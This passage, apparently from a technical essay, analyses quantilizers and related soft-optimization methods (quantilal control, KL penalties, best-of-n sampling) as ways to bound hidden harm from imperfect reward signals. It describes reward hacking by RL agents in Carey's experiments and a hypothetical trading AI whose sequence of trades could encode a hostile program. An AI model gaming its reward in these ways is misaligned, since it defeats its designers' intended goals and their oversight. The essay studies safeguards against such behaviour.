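That would improve on the ordinary rule, where every narrowing of the slice raises the permitted harm. But in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn couldn't see where the gain comes from. The condition at the end of Taylor's argument looked to him identical to the one for an ordinary quantilizer, so it seemed to produce the same algorithm. He suspected he was missing something and asked readers for an explanation.

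## How safety and performance change as the quantile narrows

Designers who use the ordinary rule choose one number, q. Halving q doubles the worst-case expected cost, k/q, for any task. It also raises the average score by an amount that depends on how U varies among the actions that γ is likely to produce.

### What a narrower slice gains

Let S(q) be the average of U over the top fraction q of γ. Financial analysts call this quantity the superquantile or conditional value at risk, and use it to average the worst of a portfolio's possible losses. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, derived its formula for a range of standard distributions. Four distributions are enough to show how much S(q) can vary with the shape of the distribution.

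If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the top fraction q of scores runs from 1 − q to 1, so its average is S(q) = 1 − q/2. Narrowing the quantile gains little in this case, because imitation already averages 0.5 and no quantile can average more than 1.

If scores are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the share of actions scoring above t is e^(−t), so the cut-off for the top fraction q is ln(1/q). Under this distribution, scores above any cut-off exceed it by 1 on average, so the average score in the top fraction is S(q) = 1 + ln(1/q). Each tenfold reduction in q raises this average by about 2.3.

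If scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, S(q) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, divided by q. For small q this is roughly √(2 ln(1/q)), because the curve's tail shrinks like e^(−z²/2). This approximation is somewhat high. At q = 0.01 it gives 3.03, while the exact average is 2.67. Each tenfold reduction in q adds less than the last. Going from q = 0.1 to 0.01 raises S(q) by 0.91, and going from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it by 0.70.

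The Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. For t ≥ 1, the share of actions scoring above t is t^(−α), so the cut-off is q^(−1/α). If α > 1, the average score above the cut-off is α/(α − 1) times the cut-off. With α = 2, S(q) = 2/√q, so making q a hundred times smaller multiplies the average score by ten.

Even this growth is too slow to keep up with k/q. If hidden costs are never negative, the guaranteed true utility is

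$$
G(q) = S(q) - \frac{k}{q} = \frac{q\,S(q) - k}{q}
$$

The product qS(q) is the part of γ's average score that comes from the top slice. If γ's average score is finite, that part shrinks to zero along with q. The numerator then approaches −k while the denominator approaches zero, so whenever k is above 0 the guarantee falls without limit. (This assumes a continuous range of actions. With a finite list of plans the fall stops once only the top plan is left.)

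### The best q

The guarantee on the right-hand side of the formula is found by adding up U over the slice, subtracting the constant k, and dividing by the size of the slice. Narrowing the slice removes the actions at the cut-off, which raises the guarantee if the cut-off score is below it and lowers the guarantee if the score is above it. The best q is therefore the one at which the guarantee equals the cut-off score, which is the score M in Taylor's general solution.

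In the uniform case the cut-off is 1 − q, and setting it equal to the guarantee gives q = √(2k). With k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1, which guarantees 0.90. Imitation guarantees 0.495, and so does a 0.01-quantilizer, because its average score is 0.995 but its expected cost could be as high as 0.5.

In the exponential case the best q is k itself, and the guarantee is ln(1/k). For the Pareto distribution with α = 2, the best q is k². The normal case has no simple formula, but it's easy to solve numerically. The table gives the guarantees for k = 0.005:

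| Distribution of U under γ | q = 1 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 | Best q | Guarantee at best q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.495 | 0.90 | 0.495 | −4.00 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Normal | −0.005 | 1.70 | 2.17 | −1.63 | 0.014 | 2.19 |
| Exponential | 0.995 | 3.25 | 5.11 | 2.91 | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1.995 | 6.27 | 19.5 | 58.2 | 0.000025 | 200 |

For the same k, the best q ranges from 0.1 to 0.000025, depending on the shape of the utility distribution. Designers can find that shape by drawing actions from γ and scoring them, since they can observe U. But I'd distrust the Pareto row in practice, because at q = 0.000025 the guarantee depends on k correctly including the cost of actions that turn up once in 40,000 draws. A single kind of action that rare, with a hidden cost of 200, would account for all of k.

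Imitation is best if k is at least as large as the gap between γ's average score and its lowest score. In the uniform case, that means a k of 0.5 or more. Normally distributed scores have no lowest value, so it is always better to drop at least the very worst actions.

When U is exponential, underestimating k does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the true k is 0.005. If the designers' estimate is nine times too high, they choose q = 0.045 and get a guarantee of 3.99, compared with 5.30 for a correct estimate. If their estimate is nine times too low, they choose q = 0.00056 and the actual guarantee is −0.50. When U is uniform, both errors give a guarantee of 0.83. Designers who are unsure of k should therefore favor a larger q.

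### When the limit on catastrophes runs out

If one draw from γ is disastrous with probability p, a quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most p/q. When p is one in 10,000, this limit is 1% for a 0.01-quantilizer and 10% for a 0.001-quantilizer. At q = 0.0001 it reaches 100%, because disasters could fill the whole slice that the quantilizer draws from. The limit gives no assurance at that q or any smaller one.

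The disaster rate p limits how small q can be. Designers who will accept a 1% chance of disaster need q to be at least 100p. If one human plan in a thousand is disastrous, they can narrow the quantile no further than the best tenth of what people do. Ten thousand draws from γ without a disaster would put p below 3 in 10,000 and justify a q of 0.03.

### Too wide and too narrow

The bound describes the worst case, and the actual result depends on how the harmful actions score. Stuart Armstrong illustrated this by plotting actions by score and hidden harm. Most actions form a large clump with mediocre scores and little harm. A thinner tail of more skilful actions scores higher and still does little harm. A much thinner tail beyond it has even higher scores but does enormous harm, and the maximizer's choice is at its far tip.

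A quantilizer does well here if its slice takes in the skilful tail and most of the slice is cheap. If the slice is too wide, mediocre actions swamp the skilful ones. If it is too narrow, only the costly tip remains. For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 equally likely plans score 1, another 95 score 10, and 5 score 20 but have a hidden cost of 100 each:

| q | Average U | Expected hidden cost | Expected true utility |
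|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 50 | −35 |

The designers see only the second column, and it rises all the way down.

In Armstrong's least hopeful picture, skill alone can't earn a high score, and the only way to get one is to do a lot of harm. He concluded that any attempt to push up the score would then end badly, including a quantilizer's, and that the mistake was choosing a terrible way to score actions. I think that's right, though a quantilizer with a large q would at least limit the damage.

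A different rule picks among all the actions whose scores are within some percentage of the maximum. It is less likely than quantilizing to include mediocre actions, but more likely to leave only harmful ones. The k/q bound also doesn't hold for this rule, because there may be only one action within range of the maximum, and the rule would then always choose it.

His other suggestion was to change the task so that the skilful tail is sure to exist. For example, designers could ask the system for one paperclip, cap its utility at one, and give it some metal, simple machinery and manipulator arms. If there is one safe way to make the paperclip, there are probably many similar ones, and they could fill the slice. This relies on people knowing in advance that a safe way exists, which is plausible for a paperclip and less so for harder tasks.

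### Setting q from the quality of the score

Jeremy Gillen, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, argues that a limit on hidden cost is a poor way to choose q, because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. He would instead set q by measuring how reliable the system's estimate of value is.

Gillen measures reliability by the probability density that the system's distribution over utility functions gives to each policy's true utility. He assumes that the average negative logarithm of this density under γ is at most B. A small B means that the system's beliefs about value are accurate on ordinary behaviour.

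He then extends q to any policy that reweights γ. If the policy gives each action a probability proportional to its probability under γ times a factor L, its q is the average of L under γ divided by the largest value of L. For an ordinary quantilizer, L is 1 inside the slice and 0 outside, so this gives the usual q. The proof of the k/q bound still works. Negative log densities can be below zero, so Gillen adds a constant C to keep them non-negative, and the system's average error under the new policy is at most (B + C)/q − C.

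That leaves a set of utility functions that could still be the true one, and the set grows as q shrinks. Gillen picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over that set, which balances the two effects without anyone choosing q by hand. When the system's beliefs about value improve, the method allows more optimization.

A commenter on the post worried that it will always be tempting to let the system optimize a little more. Gillen replied that a q derived from theory might be slightly less tempting to adjust than one set by hand. The uniform example shows why the temptation is strong. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.05 visibly raises the average score from 0.95 to 0.975, but nobody can see the guarantee drop from 0.90 to 0.875.

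### Cutting off the very top

Skipping the top-ranked actions, for instance by sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles, does not improve the worst case, because an adversary could move the harm to whatever range the system samples from.

But real errors don't come from an adversary, and there are natural cases where the highest-scoring actions are worse on average than some with lower scores. *AISC team report*, from a group at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, works through several. In one, the true values of actions are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and each score is the true value plus a random error whose typical size varies a lot from action to action. The actions with the highest expected true value are those with scores fairly close to zero. A very high score can only have come from a large error, so it carries almost no information about the true value.

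This doesn't happen with every kind of error. The group tried a family of distributions with adjustable tails and found that expected true value stopped rising with the score only when the errors had a heavy tail that was also heavier than the true values' tail. In another example, with errors from three sources, expected true value dipped at middling scores as well as high ones, so removing only the top of the ranking would have left the dip in the middle.

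Cutting off the highest-ranked actions helps designers who know roughly how the errors behave. If they knew exactly, they could calculate the best percentile and have the system always take the action at that percentile, with no need for randomness. Gillen suggested this possibility but cautioned that the best percentile is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions.

How much the cut lowers the average score depends on the shape of U. In the uniform case, removing the top 1% of actions from a wider slice lowers the average by 0.005. In the Pareto case with α = 2, a 0.01-quantilizer averages 20, and removing the best tenth of its slice lowers that to about 15. Much of the benefit of a heavy tail comes from the highest-scoring actions, which designers have most reason to distrust.

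There are also cases where narrowing the quantile barely improves performance. The AISC group considered a system choosing a point in a space with many dimensions, where the loss grows with the squared distance from the best point and γ is roughly uniform nearby. Nearly all of the quantile then has a loss close to the cut-off. With 100 dimensions, only about 0.5% of it has a loss more than 10% below the cut-off. In the same case, going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 reduces the loss by less than 5%, while the permitted harm rises tenfold. The group was not sure that real action spaces look like this.

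### Is a quantilizer a maximizer with a short output?

A critic on LessWrong argued that quantilizing adds nothing to the older idea of limiting an AI's output. The critic claimed that a q-quantilizer performs as well as a perfect maximizer whose output is at most log₂(1/q) bits long, give or take a constant number of bits. That limit is about 7 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q of one in a million. MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with it, so the critic judged quantilizers a failure.

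Suppose shorter strategies are more probable, so that a strategy n bits long has a probability of about 2^(−n). The best strategy of up to n bits then has a probability of at least about 2^(−n). If q is no larger than that strategy's probability, the slice contains nothing ranked lower, so the quantilizer does at least as well as the maximizer.

The other half uses a program that lists strategies drawn from γ with a fixed random-number generator. About one in every 1/q of them is in the top fraction q, so one should appear within the first few times 1/q entries. Stating its position, m, takes about log₂(1/q) bits. A maximizer can output "run this program and use entry m", so it does at least as well as some strategy in the slice.

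The first half depends on weighting strategies by length, which a γ based on human behaviour doesn't do. "Write a program that searches for the best plan and carries it out" is a short instruction, so length-weighting makes it fairly probable, even if people rarely do it. A doctor's ordinary working day is common but would take many bits to describe. A short strategy that no human would try can be far outside the slice, and the maximizer can still choose it.

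A program that lists strategies drawn from human behaviour has to contain a model of that behaviour. The "constant" is then the size of that model, which could be billions of bits, compared with 7 bits for the choice itself.

If the maximizer is given a list of 100 plans drawn from γ and picks one by outputting a number from 1 to 100, it is close to a 0.01-quantilizer. But it also has the same kind of safety guarantee, because no plan becomes more than 100 times likelier than under γ, so the expected hidden cost is at most 100k. The critic is right that a quantilizer over random programs is little better than a maximizer with a short output. However, there is no reason to think that random programs have a small k, so they would be a strange choice for γ.

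Counting bits is still a useful way to describe how hard a quantilizer optimizes. The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure of intelligence based on the proportion of random policies that do at least as well as the one being tested. Gillen points out that −log q matches this measure if the random policies are drawn from γ. He suggests thinking of a 0.001-quantilizer over human actions as about as capable as a one-in-a-thousand person, but warns against relying too heavily on this comparison.

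### What experiments have found

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test in a grid of tiles. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile that appeared to give a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent, which spread itself over tiles with observed rewards above a threshold, earned a similar observed reward and a much higher true one, though with more variation between runs. The best threshold depended on the number of goal tiles, as expected, since an agent dividing its time equally between the high-scoring tiles would average a true reward of 0.45 with one goal tile and 0.72 with four.

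Carey used more complex tasks and human demonstrations. Two were Video Pinball and Hopper, the pinball game and one-legged robot described earlier. In the third, Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley between two hills as quickly as possible, but the score given to the agent is how far to the right the car is.

Carey had 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. For each quantilizer, he ranked the attempts by score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared the results with plain imitation of all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent trained on the flawed score. He describes using values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but his results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and his main positive finding is at 0.01.

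The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on true performance in all three tasks. The learning agents got high scores by gaming them: the car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Carey had chosen scores that were easy to game, so beating these agents is not a demanding test.

In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with a larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory suggests nearly the reverse, because Video Pinball is the only one of the three environments where hidden benefits are impossible and the guarantee applies.

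One likely reason is that the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little data for training a deep network, while the top 1% of the Hopper attempts is 38. Carey notes that his quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and only approximated the ideal policy. Human Hopper players who leaned forward also tended to perform well, so selecting on the score selected better players. With five training runs per method, the experiments give some support for quantilizing over maximizing but little for quantilizing over imitation.

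*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same trade-off in robotics without naming quantilizers. The researchers used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each step they drew N candidate movements from the model, scored them in a simulator with deliberate errors, and picked the highest-scoring one. Increasing N is similar to narrowing the quantile, since no movement can become more than N times as likely as it was under the original model.

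The experiment covered 60 tasks, each run ten times. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the simulator had no errors. Selecting with a flawed score therefore helped a little on average, but in some tasks it made results worse. With a simulator that exaggerated the arm's movements, safe completion in the hardest set of tasks near human hands fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out these cases because they showed the effect strongly, and each percentage in that set comes from only 50 runs.

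Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing at random among the 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. When the simulator made the arm respond too weakly, a moderate preference for high scores raised safe completion to 53.0%, from 48.7% when the robot always took the top candidate. With a very weak preference, most of the gain over no selection disappeared. The best setting depended on the kind of simulator error. With random errors in the predicted positions of objects, the improvement was only about one percentage point.

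## Why the bound weakens over many decisions

The k/q bound covers one draw from the base distribution, but a trading system places thousands of orders, and a household robot acts every few seconds. If such a system quantilizes each decision separately, its total harm can far exceed k/q.

Suppose a system makes T decisions in a row, with the same q each time. The probability of a whole sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities at each step, and quantilizing can multiply every one of those by up to 1/q. So for the sequence as a whole,

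$$
\frac{Q(a_1,\dots,a_T)}{\gamma(a_1,\dots,a_T)} \le \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}
$$

With q = 0.5 and ten decisions, a quantilizer can make a sequence of choices up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it is under γ. It reaches this limit if every decision is between two options that are equally likely under γ. The quantilizer then takes the higher-scoring option every time, so it always produces the same sequence, which γ would produce on average once in 1,024 runs. If that sequence leads to a disaster, the quantilizer is certain to cause it.

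A larger q makes the bound weaken more slowly, but it still weakens. At q = 0.9, the system discards only the worst tenth of its options at each step, yet after 100 decisions the bound allows more than 37,000 times the expected harm of the base distribution.

### Two games

Taylor used two independent games to show how quantilizing decisions separately differs from quantilizing them together. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as a score. The base distribution γ is uniform over both numbers, and q is 1/8.

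Quantilizing each game separately means picking both numbers between 0.875 and 1. Plotted in the unit square, these pairs fill a corner with an area of 1/64. Quantilizing the games together means picking from the eighth of pairs with the highest totals, which are those that add up to 1.5 or more. These pairs fill a triangle that contains the corner.

Suppose all the hidden cost is in the corner. A draw from γ lands there one time in 64. Separate quantilizing lands there every time, so it multiplies the expected cost by 64. Joint quantilizing lands there one time in eight, so it multiplies the expected cost by 8, the most the original bound allows. Joint quantilizing is safer, but its average total is lower, about 1.67 against 1.875 for separate quantilizing.

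The gap widens with more games. Here are four ways to play 100 of them:

| Rule | Average total score | Limit on the density ratio of a whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from γ | 50 | 1 |
| Quantilize each game, q = 0.977 | 51.1 | 10 |
| Quantilize the whole run, q = 0.1 | 55.1 | 10 |
| Quantilize each game, q = 0.1 | 95 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

The q in the second row keeps the limit for the whole run at ten, and it lets the system discard only the worst 2.3% of its options in each game, which hardly improves on γ. Joint quantilizing gains about five times as much under the same limit. But most of the 45 points in the last row come from departing from γ a hundred times.

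### When costs add up

One assumption brings the factor back down to 1/q, which is that the total hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each decision. The expected total is then the sum of the expected costs, and the single-decision bound applies to each:

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a_t)\right] \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t
$$

Here k_t is the mean cost of decision t under the base distribution γ. For a run of any length, the right-hand side is 1/q times the expected total cost of drawing every decision from γ.

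The base cost still grows with the number of decisions. If one draw from γ has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000 per decision. Over 1,000 decisions, that rises to as much as 10%, compared with 0.1% for drawing from γ each time.

The assumption is reasonable for disasters that a single action can cause, because the chance of at least one such disaster is at most the sum of the separate chances. The assumption also requires the decisions to be independent, as Taylor's games are. Suppose a quantilizer that drives a car first decides whether to take a mountain road in the snow. If it takes the road more often than people do, it makes more of its later decisions in conditions where ordinary driving is more dangerous. The k that people measured on ordinary trips is then too low.

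### A harmful pattern of ordinary trades

Taylor also gave an example where adding up costs fails completely. An AI trades one share of Google every minute, and γ makes buying and selling equally likely. Another computer records each trade as a bit, 0 for buy and 1 for sell, and after a million bits it runs the file as a program. If the bits happen to form the source code of a hostile AI, the computer runs that AI.

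The harm in this sequence lies entirely in the pattern of trades. γ makes each individual trade with a probability of 50%, so if costs added up across trades, the trader would be at most twice as costly as γ. But the chance that γ would produce a particular pattern of a million trades is one in 2 to the power of a million.

Taylor noted that quantilizing each trade independently would not lead to this outcome, because a system that scores each trade by one minute's profit has no reason to spell out a program. But if the system scored each trade by its long-run consequences, and U favoured running the program, then whichever of the two options continued the code would score higher at every minute and would fill a slice of 0.5 by itself.

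A less exact pattern can also cause harm. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 trades, and a market crashes if it buys 556 times or more. If the base distribution γ buys with 50% probability at each step, the chance of a crash is about one in 4,500. A 0.9-quantilizer that slightly prefers buying raises that probability to 55.6% at each step and causes the crash about half the time. The crash becomes more than 2,000 times as likely, although no single trade becomes more than about 1.11 times as likely.

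Taylor left open whether some intermediate assumption would permit ordinary repeated quantilizing but rule out the program-writing trader.

### What should count as one action

Designers can have the quantilizer rank single trades, plans for a day, or whole policies, where a policy is a rule for how the system responds to anything it might observe. If it ranks policies, it draws only once for the entire future. The factor is then 1/q however many actions follow, and harm from a combination of actions counts towards k like any other harm. A 0.5-quantilizer over complete million-trade sequences could at most double the tiny chance of writing the hostile program.

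Long policies are hard to work with. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are already 10²⁰ sequences of actions, before allowing for different responses to different observations. A system can draw a batch of policies from γ and score only those, but it has to predict how each one would turn out over the whole period before it acts, and any errors in those predictions become errors in U.

Determining k is also much harder. If one draw is a month of somebody's work, collecting 10,000 draws takes more than 800 years of work.

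Kosoy has suggested a middle course, in which the system quantilizes over short stretches of behaviour and scores each one by the user's estimate, at the end of the stretch, of the chance of eventual success. In chess, the system would repeatedly steer towards a position that the player judges good but would need luck to reach unaided. Over a whole game, it should play much better than the player but worse than a program that simply tries to win.

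This removes the system's own long-range target, which could push hundreds of small departures in the same direction, but it doesn't lower the density ratio for a whole game. The system now relies heavily on the user's estimates. Chess is a worrying example, because computers are so much stronger than people that people may misjudge many of the best moves.

### Quantilal control

Kosoy's earlier work gives a full mathematical treatment for Markov decision processes. In these models, a system is in one of a set of states, each with a reward. It picks an action and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

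Kosoy gives each state an unknown, nonnegative penalty. The hidden cost is the sum of the penalties along the way, with later ones counting for less. A trusted base policy, σ, replaces γ. Designers know only that the average penalty under σ is at most k.

Let Z_π(s) be the share of its time that a policy π spends in state s, again giving later moments less weight. A *quantilal* policy is one that maximizes

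$$
\mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R] - k \max_{s} \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}
$$

This is the policy's average reward under the worst penalties that the assumption allows. As in the single-decision proof, an adversary does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state where the density ratio is highest. The second term is therefore k times that highest ratio, which compares time spent in states instead of probabilities of sequences.

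For example, suppose the base policy spends 90% of its time on routine work with a reward of 0, 9% on skilled work with a reward of 10, and 1% on a risky shortcut with a reward of 20. Let k be 0.5. A system that could divide its time freely would act as an ordinary 0.1-quantilizer over time, spending 90% of it on skilled work and 10% on the shortcut. Its average reward would be 11. Both shares are ten times those of the base policy, so the guarantee is 11 − 10k = 6.

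But if every day of skilled work or shortcuts needs a day of routine preparation, the system must spend at least half its time on routine work, and the best guarantee falls to 3. The solution is no longer a top fraction, because routine work, the lowest-scoring state, takes up half the time. Kosoy points out that quantilal policies have no simple description as a top fraction, because a system can't always divide its time as a quantilizer would.

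Quantilal policies share several properties with ordinary optimal ones. There is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time. If later rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step, there is one that depends only on the current state. With this discounting, the guaranteed value changes continuously with the rewards, the transition probabilities and the other parameters. If σ also depends only on the current state, the guaranteed value converges as the discount factor approaches 1.

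An optimal quantilal policy differs from an ordinary optimal policy in two ways. It generally has to act at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do. It also depends on where the system starts, because the starting point affects which states the base policy visits.

Kosoy's algorithm finds the guaranteed value by taking the adversary's side and searching for the penalties that leave the best possible policy worst off. This search is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. To recover a policy, the algorithm goes through the state-action pairs one at a time and uses binary search to find the highest minimum probability it can impose on each action without lowering the value. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem's description. This method gives a policy as close to quantilal as the designer likes, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy*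 (Kosoy, 2018) showed that an exact one can also be computed in polynomial time. So for a known environment with a manageable number of states, quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

The ratio between two policies' probabilities can be far smaller for states than for whole sequences. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), which is about estimating how well one policy would do from data on another, gives an example with an odd number of states in a circle. One policy steps right with some probability and left otherwise, and the other has the two probabilities swapped. In the long run both spend equal time in every state, so the ratio for states is 1. But if the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, ten steps to the right are 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times likelier under one policy than under the other. Statisticians call the growth of this ratio with sequence length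 the curse of horizon. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that in a true Markov decision process, the ratio for states at each stage is enough.

The bound in Kosoy's model holds only if the states include everything that matters to the harm. In the share-trading example, if the state is only the current share price, the model cannot represent the danger and the bound is false. If the state includes the contents of the file, the method works, because the base policy almost never reaches a file containing the hostile program, and a policy that wrote one would have a very large ratio. But there are then 2 to the power of a million possible files, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is useless. Kosoy's model answers Taylor's open question in principle, but the list of states it needs may be too long to write down.

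### An agent that chooses a state and stays there

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* uses another approach, which involves only one random choice. In its model, the reward an agent observes is accurate in most states but may be completely wrong in a few. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

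The agent first wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states where the observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random with equal probability, goes there and stays. Rewards are between 0 and 1. The researchers assume that at most q of the states are corrupt, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it can stay wherever it likes. They also assume that good states are common, meaning that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

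At least (1 − δ)|S| states then reach the threshold, where |S| is the number of states. In the worst case q of them are corrupt and worth nothing, and the others are worth exactly δ. The agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets per step than an agent that knew the truth, is at most

$$
1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right)
$$

A higher threshold means better honest states but a shorter list, in which the corrupt ones are a larger share. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

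$$
\text{regret} \le 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{q}{|S|}}\right)^{2}
$$

In this formula, q is the number of corrupt states, not a quantile. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. If 1% are corrupt, the regret is at most 0.19. Agents that maximize observed reward can have regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

This is another form of the limit on the catastrophe rate. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the list contains at least 3.2% of all states, so the agent's chance of picking a corrupt one is at most 0.1/3.2, or about 3%. The base distribution is uniform over states, and people trust it because they assume that corrupt states are rare, regardless of what humans would do. Since the agent draws once and keeps to its choice, the risk doesn't compound over many decisions.

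Randomizing over states, rather than over actions or policies, makes a difference. Suppose an agent has 100 actions. One leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, and the other 99 lead to the same corrupt state, with an observed reward of 1. An agent that randomizes over actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while one that randomizes over the two states will end up there half the time. Sampling among high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because many of them may get their reward from one corrupt state.

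Few real tasks let an agent earn a high reward by staying in one state. The researchers therefore define a general version that groups states into separate sets, each supplying the reward for one policy, and chooses policies in proportion to the size of their sets. They say this version is unsuitable for practical use because it has to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state. Its guarantee also weakens when the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states.

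The paper's grid experiments also violate the assumption that good states are common. On a grid of 25 tiles with one corrupt tile, the formula gives a threshold of 0.8. With four goal tiles, this was the best of the three thresholds the researchers tried, with an average true reward of 0.77. With one goal tile, it was the worst, averaging 0.05 against 0.38 for a threshold of 0.2.

### Recent work on drift over long sequences

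Kosoy's penalty depends on the single state with the highest ratio. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead penalizes the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that a policy visits and those that a base policy visits. This divergence is the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1, and it equals 9 for a 0.1-quantilizer.

The bound on the average error can be tighter when we know something about the typical size of the errors. If the error in U has a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, a 0.1-quantilizer can shift the mean error by at most 3, the square root of its chi-squared divergence from the base policy. If we know only that the mean absolute error is 1 under the base policy, the bound is 10.

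Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. They compared penalties for drifting from the base policy in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose management, and in training a language model. In all of them, penalizing drift in visited states gave better true performance than penalizing drift in action probabilities. In some environments, they found it hard to tune the action penalty so that it prevented reward hacking (scoring well on the proxy and badly on the true reward) but still allowed real improvement.

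The penalty on states is also hard to tune. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested in four small gridworlds whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a policy that hacks the reward, and in many cases found none. For example, if the starting policy scores 10, an honest improvement scores 12 and a hack scores 100, and the improvement and the hack are equally far from the starting policy, both receive the same penalty and the hack ranks higher at any penalty weight. Penalizing distance from the base policy limits how much harm a system can do, but it doesn't distinguish good departures from bad ones.

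All these methods leave designers to choose how much drift to allow. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses data to set a cap on the density ratio. The user states a tolerable rate of violations, and the method reweights records of a safe policy's behaviour to estimate how often a more aggressive policy would break the rules. Picking the most aggressive policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk was underestimated by chance. The method therefore accepts a cap only if the estimated violation rate, plus a margin for error, stays within the user's limit for that cap and every smaller one it tried.

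Prinster and colleagues prove guarantees that hold with limited data and over several rounds in which the system learns from its own results. In a test on designing biological molecules, moderate caps even improved performance, because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. But the method needs losses that people can observe, which excludes hidden costs. The tolerance also applies to the expected loss of each decision, so a 1% violation rate still permits about ten violations in 1,000 decisions.

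Another option is to set one budget for a whole episode, usually on KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio. KL divergence adds up over steps. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, without discounting, penalizing it at every step is equivalent to penalizing it over the full sequence. A 0.5-quantilizer uses at most 0.69 nats per decision, so it can use 20 nats in 29 decisions. A budget of 20 nats is enough to guarantee an outcome that the base policy would produce once in 485 million runs.

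A system with a fixed KL budget for a whole episode can still use it all at once. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a 2024 paper on KL penalties, a language-model agent with an imperfect reward had a budget of 20 nats per episode. By using enough of it at the start, the agent could lock itself into giving empty replies, which were initially very unlikely under the base model. With 10 nats it could not guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly the whole budget trying and partly succeeded.

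## Best-of-n sampling and KL penalties in language models

A language model is a probability distribution that developers can sample from, so it is a ready-made candidate for γ. An action is a complete response to a prompt, and drawing from γ means letting the base model answer, though the base model may not be safe enough for this. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The reward model learns from limited data, so its scores are an imperfect proxy utility U.

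Developers commonly use one of two methods to raise the score while staying near the base model. In best-of-n sampling, the method used in the robot experiments, they keep the highest-scoring of n responses. With a KL penalty, they train the model further by reinforcement learning and subtract from its reward a multiple of its KL divergence from the base model. Like a quantilizer, best-of-n sampling limits the density ratio, but a KL penalty does not.

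### Best-of-n keeps the cost bound

Let F(a) be the probability that a base-model response scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns a when all n draws score no higher than a and at least one of them is a itself. If no two responses tie, this happens with probability

$$
B_n(a) = F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n
$$

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed. The difference F(a) − F⁻(a) is just γ(a). Factoring the difference of powers gives γ(a) multiplied by a sum of n terms, none larger than 1, so B_n(a) is at most nγ(a). The proof of the k/q bound then applies with n in place of 1/q, and the expected hidden cost is at most nk.

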